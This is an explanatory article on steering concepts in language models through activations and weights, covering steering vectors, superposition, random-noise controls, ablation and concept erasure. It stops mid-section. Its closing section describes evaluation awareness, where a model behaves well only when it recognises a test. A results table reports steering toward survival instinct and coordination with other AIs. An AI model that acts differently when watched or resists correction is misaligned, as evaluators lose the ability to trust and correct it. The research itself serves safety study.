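# Steering concepts in language models through activations and weights, compared with random noise

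## Activations, weights and concept directions

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). People usually change its output by rewording the prompt or training the model further. A third way is to keep the same prompt and alter the numbers inside the network. Since about 2023, researchers have mostly done this by activation steering. They look for a direction in the model's internal state that seems to track a concept, such as positive sentiment or the French language, and push the state along that direction while the model runs.

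Researchers compare steering with random noise to test whether the concept matters. If adding a random vector of the same size to the activations changed the output just as much and in the same way, the concept would not explain the result. Researchers also add noise to the model's weights, sometimes to study how the noise itself changes behaviour.

### One forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a forward pass is one run of the transformer from input text to next-token probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes this computation as a series of additions. The model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector of *d* numbers for each one. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, *d* is 1,600. Each token position has its own residual stream,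 an activation vector that starts as the looked-up vector and that every layer reads from and adds to.

A layer then does two things. Its attention module brings in information from the current and earlier positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

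These equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers apply before each module. After the last layer, the residual stream is the original token vector plus everything the modules have added. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 enters this sum just as an MLP's output does, and becomes part of the input to every later module.

The model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program running the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

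The weights are the entries of the model's embedding, attention, MLP and unembedding matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every prompt. The activations are the vectors the model computes with these matrices when it processes a particular text, with new ones for each token. People often use the term "attention weights" for the entries of the attention pattern, the table of how much each position draws on each earlier one. But these entries depend on the prompt, so they are activations.

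Perplexity and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are two standard measures of how an intervention changes a model's output, which is a probability distribution. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that occurs in a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. KL divergence, Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), compares the distribution *P* before the intervention with the distribution *Q* after it. It is zero when the two are identical and large when *Q* gives little probability to tokens that *P* favoured. Neither measure directly tests whether the text still makes sense, which requires measures of coherence.

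### Concepts as directions

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table" to illustrate what it could mean for a concept to be a direction. Two experiments use the model's activation vector at the last token. The first, reading, is to find a linear function of the activation whose value predicts that the subject is plural. The second, writing, is to find a vector that makes "are" more likely relative to "is" when added to the activation. If both work, the model seems to represent grammatical number along a line in activation space, with singular towards one end and plural towards the other.

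The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, that an activation's extent along this direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the direction shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues list it among hypotheses that nobody has rigorously proven. The strong form, that all concepts are linear, is probably false. Engels and colleagues argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that some features need more than one dimension, and the standard example is the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak form, that only some concepts are linear, has many supporting examples, including sentiment, gender, and the latitude and longitude of places.

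It is hard to see what evidence would refute the weak form. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a given model, layer, concept and dataset. Their best example is a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear readouts of its activations distinguished white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, which could have suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly. But when researchers tested for "my stone" against "your stone", accuracy at one of the middle layers rose to 99%, so the model did represent the board linearly, in terms the experimenters hadn't tried first. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also warns that directions can drift between layers and languages, so a direction found in one may not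 hold in another.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes reading a concept from writing it. In its framework, the vector that best detects a concept may differ from the vector that the model adds when the concept is present. A direction that predicts a concept with high accuracy is therefore only a candidate for steering.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering doesn't need the hypothesis to be true in general, only for approximate linear structure to be common and stable enough to be useful. This seems right, but much of the paper's evidence for that structure is that steering works. The hypothesis therefore isn't an independent reason to expect a given steering vector to work, and each vector needs its own test.

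### Superposition and random directions

Testing a vector against noise requires measuring how much of a concept the vector contains. Three quantities are enough for this, and they can be illustrated in three dimensions.

Let the activation be h = (2, 3, 6) and the concept direction be u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The norm, or length, of h is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7, and u has norm 1. The projection of h onto u is the sum of the products of matching entries, 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 + 6 × 0 = 3.6. This is the amount of the concept in h. The cosine between h and u is the projection divided by the norm of h, 3.6/7 ≈ 0.51. It would be 1 if h pointed along u, and 0 if the two were perpendicular (orthogonal). Adding 2u to h raises the projection by 2, to 5.6, and leaves the part of h perpendicular to u unchanged.

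If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a 4,096-dimensional space could hold only 4,096 concepts, just as three-dimensional space could hold only three. That looks like far fewer than a language model seems to represent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) suggests that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. The number of such directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

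When a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the concepts interfere with each other. Levine draws five concepts in a plane as a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. When two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, projecting onto the first gives 1.31, and the extra 0.31 comes from the second. A network can tolerate this if only a few concepts are active at once. Garg and colleagues show that for *m* concepts, of which at most *k* are active at a time, on the order of *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough to read every concept linearly within a fixed error. Because this bound grows only with the logarithm of *m*, the number of concepts can be exponential in the number of dimensions.

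This result shows that superposition is possible, but it is less certain that trained language models use it. The main evidence for it is that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues point out that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, so they treat superposition as a hypothesis too. If it is true, steering one concept will also affect others. In the pentagon, for example, adding one unit of the first concept raises the reading of its neighbour by 0.31.

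If a vector is drawn at random in *d* dimensions, with all directions equally likely, its cosine with a fixed concept direction has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*d*. The mean is 0 by symmetry. Symmetry also lets us rotate the axes so that the concept lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine the first entry of a random vector of norm 1. The squares of that vector's *d* entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/*d*. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this result as a statistical baseline for 768 dimensions, where the standard deviation is about 0.036 and over 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero. The other rows below follow from the same formula.

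| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Typical amount of one concept in a random vector of norm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 5.8 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.36 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 (1/64) | 0.16 |

In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of norm 10 typically has a component of about 0.16 along a given concept direction, equally likely to be positive or negative. A vector of norm 10 that points along the concept direction has a component of 10, which is 64 times as large. A random vector would typically need a norm of about 640 to have a component of that size.

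The random vector still has some effect, since its norm is 10, spread thinly over thousands of directions. If a model held a million concepts in well-scattered directions, the concept closest to the random vector would have a cosine of nearly 0.08 with it, about five times the typical value. The evidence is that the model does not respond to such a thin spread as it does to a push concentrated in one direction.

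The calculation also undercuts the claim, made in some studies, that it is meaningful for unrelated concepts to have nearly perpendicular directions. Lee and colleagues note that later work weakened this claim by observing that the directions of random concepts are also nearly perpendicular in high dimensions.

### Four choices that define an intervention

Ostermann and colleagues sort ways of adapting a model by what they change: fine-tuning changes weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes activations. Their scheme doesn't cover noise. To compare noise with steering, it helps to describe each intervention by where it acts, its direction, its size, and whether it stays fixed across tokens and inputs.

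| Intervention | Where | Direction | Size | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Usually the residual stream at one or more layers | A concept direction | Steering coefficient × norm of the vector | Usually the same vector throughout |
| Activation noise, drawn once | As for steering | Random | Norm of the vector | Same vector throughout |
| Activation noise, redrawn | As for steering | Random, new at each token | Standard deviation per entry | No |
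| Weight noise | Weight matrices | Random | Standard deviation (sigma) per weight | The weights stay fixed; the shift in activations does not |

The first choice, the layer, matters in practice. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tune the layer, along with the coefficient and the token position at which they add the vector.

A steering coefficient of 5 can only be interpreted alongside the norm of the vector it multiplies. The size of the resulting push also has to be judged against the activation, since a push of norm 10 is large relative to an activation of norm 20 but small relative to one of norm 500. For Gaussian noise, researchers often report the standard deviation of each entry instead of the norm. In *d* dimensions, the norm is close to that standard deviation times √*d*, because the lengths of random vectors in high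 dimensions barely vary, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains. For example, a standard deviation of 0.16 per entry in 4,096 dimensions gives a norm of about 10.

Methods with the same name differ most in the fourth choice. The steering experiment in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt. This still affects later tokens, because attention at the later layers draws on that position. Researchers usually add the vector at every generation step, but *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) tries adding it at only a subset of steps. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) doesn't add a constant vector. It multiplies selected entries of the current activation by a factor, so larger entries change more.

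A random vector drawn once pushes every token in the same direction, as a steering vector does, so it is the fair substitute in a random vector control. Redrawing the noise at each token is a different experiment, because the noise then has no consistent direction and its average shrinks towards zero over a long answer.

Adding a matrix N of random numbers to a weight matrix W changes the output for an input x from Wx to Wx + Nx. N is the same for every prompt, but the shift Nx depends on x, so it varies from token to token. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) establishes an equivalence between weight changes and activation shifts, but only to first order, and it may fail when the changes are large. The standard deviation of weight noise and the norm of an activation shift are therefore not on a common scale. Comparing them requires running the noisy model and measuring how far its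 activations moved.

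## Boosting a concept by adding a direction

To boost a concept, a researcher adds a steering vector v to an activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + c v

The steering coefficient c sets the size of the push, and a negative c pushes away from the concept. Adding v takes almost no compute, so most of the work goes into finding it. Researchers can contrast two prompts or average over hundreds of contrasting pairs. They can also take v from a trained classifier, a sparse autoencoder, or a search for directions with large effects. Each method returns a list of *d* numbers and can pick up things other than the concept.

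### One pair of prompts

Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs two short prompts and no training. Their wedding vector for GPT-2-XL works like this:

1. Take the word "weddings" as the positive prompt and a blank space as the negative one. If the two differ in length, pad the shorter one with spaces.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer.
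3. Subtract the second record from the first, position by position, and multiply the result by c.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the first few positions at the same layer, and let the forward pass continue.

The method adds the vector at only as many positions as the contrast prompts have tokens. Turner and colleagues found that adding the vector later in the prompt steered the model more strongly, but that changing the last position reliably broke the output's syntax.

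In one of their examples, the prompt was "I went up to my friend and said". Unsteered, GPT-2-XL continued with "I'm sorry, I can't help you." The team then added a vector made from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly", and the continuation became "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season." This is a showcase example, since the team generated three completions for each demonstration and their main table of examples shows the pair they found most compelling.

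A direction computed from a single pair of prompts includes every difference between them. "Weddings" minus a blank includes what separates a plural noun from a space, as well as what separates weddings from other topics. Subtracting a more similar prompt removes more of the unrelated differences. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" made GPT-2-XL complete "I hate you because" with affection, while one attempt with "Love" minus a blank left the completion as insulting as before.

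Much of the vector's effect comes from the model's own processing of the word. Turner and colleagues tested whether the method just has the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. They took the raw token vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. This had little or no effect on how angry the text was. The same contrast recorded just before layer 2 made some samples angrier and others friendly, and the contrast recorded at layer 20 worked best.

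### The wedding tests of 2023

The first quantitative test used perplexity. If the wedding vector moves GPT-2-XL towards weddings, wedding text should become easier for the model to predict, and other text no harder. Turner and colleagues sampled 300,000 web documents, half of which contained at least one of nine wedding words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". They split the documents into sentences and measured perplexity with and without the vector, at layer 16 with c = 1. They also tested putting the word "weddings" before each sentence instead of adding the vector.

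| Perplexity relative to the unmodified model | Wedding vector | Word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding-related sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The vector and the extra word helped about equally on wedding text. On unrelated text, the extra word raised perplexity by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged.

A second test measured changes in token probabilities across 500 documents. The probability of "bride" rose about fivefold on average, and that of "wedding" nearly threefold. The largest average fall, for "Image", was about 30%, and the tokens that fell had no obvious theme. These changes are better evidence than the perplexity ratio that the vector carries the concept, since a random vector wouldn't be expected to favour "bride". But the vector also at least doubled the probabilities of the unrelated tokens "OG" and "08", which were among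 the biggest gainers. Turner and colleagues suspected that superposition was the cause.

They then generated text with the vector added at each layer in turn. Steering already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and became less effective after that. At layer 6, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering.

In another experiment, the team added only the first *n* of the vector's 1,600 entries, and wedding words became more common fairly smoothly as *n* grew. The team had expected half a vector to point in a very different direction, but the result seems less surprising than the paper suggests. If the entries are of similar size, half the vector has a cosine of about 0.71 with the whole, and its component along the original direction is half as long as the full vector. Wedding words should therefore increase gradually if the effect depends on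 that component. The exception was one prompt on which 1,120 entries produced more wedding talk than all 1,600.

Sentiment steering gave smaller effects. Turner and colleagues asked models to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment, using the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. With Llama-3-8B, the share of negative reviews that received a positive continuation rose from 42% without steering to 67% with it. The share of positive reviews that received a negative continuation rose from 14% to 27%.

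The method's results also varied across models. The wedding results were replicated on GPT-J-6B, another model of that period, but three vectors failed on Llama-1-13B: the anger vector, one meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and one meant to stop it talking about people getting hurt.

### Averaging over many pairs

A natural fix for the accidents of one pair is to use hundreds. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with multiple-choice questions. Each question had two answers, one that matched a behaviour and one that showed its opposite. For corrigibility, a willingness to let people modify the model, a typical question asked whether the model would consent to a change in how it speaks. The researchers appended the letter of each answer in turn, recorded the activation at that letter, and averaged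 the differences:

v = (1/*n*) Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, other letter)]

The vector v is a difference in means. The two prompts in a pair differ by a single token, so the rest of the question doesn't directly contribute to v. At run time, the researchers added the same v at every position after the user's prompt. Making a vector took under five minutes on one GPU.

The answer letter can also bias the vector. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separated by whether the letter was A or B. This difference cancels in the average if the matching answer is A in half the questions. But if it is A in 60% of them, the vector keeps 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the difference between "A" and "B", and adding it will make the model choose A more often, regardless of the answer's content. The researchers plotted the activations to check whether they separated by behaviour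 as well as by letter. The separation by behaviour appeared about a third of the way through the layers, often suddenly. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, it was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

They tested seven behaviours on 50 held-out questions each. The table gives the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the matching answer, with the vector added at layer 13 and no system prompt.

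| Behaviour | c = −1 | c = 0 | c = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

In six of the seven rows, the scores moved as intended. In the sycophancy row, both adding and subtracting the vector lowered the score. The choice of layer may be part of the reason, since the best layer for this model was usually 14 or 15. On open-ended questions, the smaller model did respond to the sycophancy vector. It praised a user's plan to eat only dessert when c = 2 and advised against the plan when c = −2.

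Averaging removes what varies at random between pairs, but keeps anything that the positive examples consistently share. If the positive examples in a sentiment dataset are mostly about films and the negative ones mostly about broken appliances, more data of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of a direction that mixes sentiment with subject matter. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) object to plain averages because a few tokens dominate them, so the result can encode particular words more than a theme. They propose giving more weight to examples that express the theme strongly.

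To find those examples they use influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if a given example counted for more in training. They write prompts with two completions, one containing the concept and one without it, such as a giraffe and a cloud seen through a window. An example scores highly if giving it more weight would favour the giraffe completion while changing the model's other predictions little. They compute separate scores at each layer, so an example can count heavily at one layer and hardly at all at another. Dixon and colleagues report better steering than earlier methods of the same family on toxicity, truthfulness and getting the model to write about a given object. But their intervention rescales activations as well as shifting them, so it does not directly test a reweighted v.

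### Probes, autoencoders and MELBO vectors

A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled activations to predict a concept. A linear probe for sentiment multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of a weight vector w, sums the products, and adds a constant b. It predicts "positive" when the result, w · h + b, is above zero. Because w has the same length as h, we can scale it to norm 1 and use it as v.

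The vector w is trained to separate the classes, and the best direction for that can differ from the one in which the concept moves activations. Suppose positive sentiment raises two entries of h by 1 each, but the first entry has a variance of 1 from other causes and the second a variance of 4. The difference in means is (1, 1). If the variation is Gaussian and independent, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance and so points along (1, 0.25). It gives the second entry a quarter of the weight because that entry is noisier, although the concept moves both equally. The cosine between the two directions is 0.86 here and can be far lower in thousands of dimensions. A probe can also rely on any incidental cue in its training data, such as film vocabulary. Panickssery and colleagues describe an early truthfulness method by Li and colleagues that, perhaps for such reasons,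 used probes only to choose which attention heads to change. It then shifted those heads along the difference in means.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It turns an activation into a long list of non-negative numbers f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(E h + b), ĥ = D f + b′

ReLU sets negative entries to zero. In the simplest version, training uses a very large number of activations from ordinary text and minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of f. Each column of D is an SAE feature. To steer towards weddings, one finds a feature that is active on wedding text, uses it as v, and adds a multiple of v to the activation.

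A person or another model names a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. The name describes when the feature is active, which may differ from the effect of adding it. A feature that looks like "weddings" may actually respond to formal invitations. The autoencoder may also have no feature for a concept that was rare in its training text.

A MELBO vector starts from no concept at all. The name is short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors". One picks an early layer, a later layer and a norm R, and searches for the v with ‖v‖ = R that changes the later layer the most. In a simple version, the search maximises

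Σ ‖z(v) − z(0)‖²

where z(v) is the later-layer activation with v added, z(0) is the same activation without it, and the sum runs over the tokens of one or more prompts. The search follows the gradient from a random start, and different starts can lead to different vectors. A single prompt is enough, but the method needs gradients through the model, which Activation Addition and difference in means don't.

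This procedure can't search for a chosen concept, such as weddings, so the user has to run it several times, read the steered text, and then decide what each vector seems to do. The norm R needs tuning, because a small R changes little and a large one produces gibberish. The search also rewards any large change, including one that comes from pushing the activation to values that ordinary text would never produce. The resulting behaviour may then be something the model wouldn't do under any realistic prompt.

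### Angle and norm

Adding v to an activation h changes both its direction and its norm. For example, if h has norm 100 and v is a unit vector perpendicular to h, adding 50v turns h by arctan(50/100) = 26.6° and raises its norm to √(100² + 50²) = 111.8.

| Size of the push | Turn | New norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7° | 100.5 |
| 50 | 26.6° | 111.8 |
| 100 | 45.0° | 141.4 |
| 1,000 | 84.3° | 1,005 |

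Turner and colleagues used a setting close to the one in the last row, though it may look extreme. Their anger vector at layer 20 had nearly the same norm as the activations they added it to, and they multiplied it by 10. They roughly estimated that the vector then determined about 90% of the residual stream at those positions.

One alternative is to rotate h towards v while keeping the norm at 100. After the same turn of 26.6°, the result has 89.4 units along the original h and 44.7 along v, so it points in the same direction as the sum but is shorter. Rotation can also turn every activation by the same angle. Adding a push of 50 turns an activation of norm 50 by 45° but one of norm 200 by only 14°, so a fixed coefficient steers some tokens much harder than others.

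The argument for rotation is that a concept lies in an activation's direction and that the activation's norm is best left unchanged. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested both claims on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each dataset, they computed a difference in means from 256 pairs and steered at a layer three-quarters of the way through the model.

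First they trained three kinds of probe: one on the raw activations, one on the activations rescaled to norm 1, and one on the norm alone. The first two were almost equally accurate and the third stayed near chance, so for these concepts the information is in the direction of the activations.

They then compared two interventions that reached the same direction with different norms. For each token, they set a target cosine γ between the steered activation and the concept direction. One method rotated the activation to reach γ, which kept its norm fixed, and the other added as much of the concept vector as that token needed. If an activation has norm 100 and starts out perpendicular to the concept, reaching γ = 0.7 by addition requires adding a vector of norm 98, which raises the activation's norm to 140. At high γ, rotation raised perplexity on ordinary text much more than addition did. Rotation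 also reduced accuracy more on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

The cleanest experiment was to rotate to the target and then multiply the norm by β. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steering tasks changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Strictly preserving the norm was therefore a mistake for strong steering, even though the norm carries almost no information about the concept.

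Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesise that a longer activation has more room for the rest of the context alongside the concept. A more mechanical explanation may be that a larger norm reduces the influence of later layers. In most transformers, each module normalises its input, so its output depends mainly on the input's direction. But that output is then added to the residual stream, where it turns a longer vector less. For example, an output of norm 20, perpendicular to the stream, turns a vector of norm 100 by 11.3° and one of norm 140 by only 8.1°. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

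When they used one fixed coefficient for all tokens, rescaling the sum back to its original norm made little difference. This rescaling also changes only the norm, not the direction, so it isn't obvious why the norm should matter so much in the earlier comparison and so little here. They steered at only one relative depth and tested only four values of β. The best norm for another layer or concept is an open question.

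### When steering fails or reverses

Adding a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever its starting value. If one activation has a component of −4 along the concept direction and another has +4, adding 5 gives 1 and 9. The first is barely positive, and the second may be beyond anything the model normally produces. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of Contrastive Activation Addition, since the coefficient alone doesn't determine the resulting behaviour. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which the same coefficient steered some inputs too little and others too much. It tries to predict from the model's internal state whether steering will succeed, before the model generates the full answer.

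Steering can also move a model away from the intended behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. They made a difference-in-means vector for each dataset from 250 training examples and added it to Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 with c = 1. On 500 further questions, they measured the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other answer. If steering raises the two logits from 2.0 and 1.5 to 2.2 and 1.9, the difference falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the sample counts as moving the wrong way.

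The vectors worked on average, but about a third of all samples moved in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst. An average increase in a behaviour can hide these reversals, so it is a poor guide to how steering will affect a particular prompt.

When Braun and colleagues redrew the training examples, vectors built from 200 to 500 of them had cosines above 0.99 with one another. The estimate was therefore stable, so too little data does not explain why it was wrong for many samples. Rewording the prompts did not help much either. The researchers tried seven prompt formats during construction, including some with added instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly best. The vectors that these formats produced from the same samples had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, which suggests that much of each vector reflected the format, yet they steered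 about equally well.

Agreement in direction among the individual differences that go into the average did predict success. Take two pairs with differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. With differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is (1, 0), but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the mean describes neither pair well. Datasets whose differences agreed, as in the first example, had larger effects and fewer reversals. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes unreliable steering mainly to inconsistent direction. It rules out variation in the size of the differences, because their norms cluster around a single typical value in every dataset.

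All of Braun and colleagues' results come from one model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the work to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. It defined steerability as the slope of the average logit difference against the coefficient. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the average positive and average negative activations divided by the total variance within the two groups. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the individual models. Controlling for dataset or layer lowered the overall correlation only to 0.74.

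The length of the mean difference could explain part of this, because a larger difference raises the ratio and may also make a larger push at a given coefficient. But the agreement measure, which ignores length, had correlations of 0.63 to 0.82, so length can't explain all of it.

To see why separation predicts success, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from many overlapping directions, with the true concept direction known. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the recovered vector and the true one. The ratio was only weakly related to how many other features were active, and unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. This suggests that steering often fails because the vector misses the concept direction, and that a researcher could detect this from the activations before steering.

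Steering can also fail when the activations do encode the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering had no effect in cases where a nonlinear probe could read a concept from the activations but the direction separating the two classes didn't line up with the model's output. Across five models, the paper's measure of linear accessibility, roughly how well the concept separates linearly in the model's output space, correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Scores from a small 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also predicted effects in Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88, so screening on a small model may be enough to rule out concepts that are unlikely to steer. The paper suggests that amplifying an SAE feature might work where a difference in means fails.

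The evidence for both predictors is so far only correlational. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that some third factor could produce both good separation and good steering. They also measured only the logits of multiple-choice answers, so a vector that scores well on their ratio could still make free-form text worse.

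## Suppressing a concept by subtracting, scaling or removing its direction

The simplest way to suppress a concept is to give its steering vector a negative coefficient. Like addition, this shifts every activation by the same amount, including those where the concept was already absent. Scaling, clamping and directional ablation instead change each activation by an amount that depends on how much of the concept it contains.

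Let u be a concept direction with norm 1, and let a = h · u be the component of the activation h along u. The last two columns show the results for two tokens whose components start at 3 and −1.

| Intervention | Formula | New component | Token at 3 | Token at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, c = 3 | h′ = h − c u | a − c | 0 | −4 |
| Scaling, s = 0.5 | h′ = h − (1 − s) a u | s a | 1.5 | −0.5 |
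| Clamping, t = 1 | h′ = h + (t − a) u | t | 1 | 1 |
| Directional ablation | h′ = h − a u | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four leave the part of h perpendicular to u unchanged. Ablation is the same as scaling with s = 0 or clamping with t = 0. With an SAE feature, one can instead clamp the feature's entry fᵢ in the list f, by adding (t − fᵢ) times the feature's column of D to the activation. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the entry can be zero when the projection isn't, and the two kinds of clamping can give different results.

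### Overshooting and the neutral value

Suppose u runs from negative to positive sentiment. Subtracting 3 makes the first token neutral but takes the second from mildly negative to strongly negative, so someone who wanted a less cheerful review may get a hostile one. The opposite of a steering vector depends on how the researcher made it. If the vector is the average activation for test prompts minus the average for ordinary conversations, subtracting it also pushes the model towards treating the prompt as an ordinary conversation. An SAE feature for weddings has no obvious opposite, and subtracting it from the activations for text about something else may produce an activation that the model would never compute without steering.

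Scaling with s between 0 and 1 can't overshoot, since it never changes the sign of a. But when a is negative, both scaling and ablation add some of the concept. For the second token, scaling with s = 0.5 raises a from −1 to −0.5, and ablation raises it to 0.

Ablation sets the component along the concept's direction to zero, which is the right target only if activations without the concept have a component near zero. In general, there is no reason to expect that. Suppose the component averages 8 on test prompts and 5 on ordinary conversations. Ablation sets it to 0 for both, which is 5 away from the ordinary average, whereas the test prompts' average was only 3 away. Clamping the component to 5 would be more sensible. Subtracting 3 would also bring the average test prompt to 5, but it would lower the average ordinary conversation to 2.

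The difference in means doesn't show whether zero is a neutral value. It is 3 whether the two averages are 8 and 5 or 3 and 0, because the subtraction cancels any offset that the two groups share. A researcher who saves only the difference vector therefore lacks the information needed to choose a neutral value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* corrects for the offset in refusal by replacing the component along the direction with a reference value, then adding as much of the direction as the user wants. It reports that this also worked on models where setting the component to zero made the output incoherent.

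Clamping and ablation also remove whatever else the model stores along u. In the pentagon of five concepts from the first section, ablating one concept reduces a neighbour's reading to about 90% of its former value (1 − 0.31²). The loss is small for one neighbour, but many concepts may share the direction.

### Concepts that survive ablation

The goal of concept erasure is to remove an attribute, such as gender, from a model's internal representations so thoroughly that no classifier of a given kind can recover it. Early work showed that removing a single direction is often not enough. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier for the attribute, removes the direction it uses, and trains another classifier on what remains. It repeats this until a new classifier does no better than chance.

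The probe example in the previous section shows why repeating the ablation helps. The difference in means was (1, 1), but the best classifier pointed along (1, 0.25). Ablating the classifier's direction leaves a difference of about (−0.18, 0.71), which is 51% as long as the original and large enough for a second classifier to detect.

Belrose and colleagues showed in 2023 that, under the usual ways of scoring classifiers, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at detecting a concept if and only if the average activation is the same with and without it. Ablating the exact difference in means therefore hides a two-valued concept from every linear classifier in one step. LEACE, the linear erasure method from the same work, meets this condition while changing the activations as little as possible.

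The guarantee applies only to one dataset and to linear readouts. If all the test prompts in the dataset are fictional stories, the ablated direction may mostly encode fiction, and the model can still recognise a test from a suspicious email address. A nonlinear readout may also still detect the concept. Suppose the component is +2 or −2, equally often, when the concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. The average is 0 in both cases, but the size of the component still reveals whether the concept is present, and an MLP can compute that size. Later layers can also reconstruct the concept from other positions in the text. To prevent this, researchers may ablate the direction at every layer and position, either directly or by editing the weights that write to the residual stream.

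### Evaluation awareness

These problems matter most when researchers suppress a concept to find out what a model would do without it. The main example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass safety evaluations but behave differently once deployed. If researchers could suppress this recognition, the evaluations might show how the model behaves in deployment.

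The difficulty is that nobody usually knows the deployment behaviour with which to compare the result. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, got around this by training a model to have a known difference. They chose type hints, optional notes in Python code that say what kind of value a variable should hold. The training had two stages:

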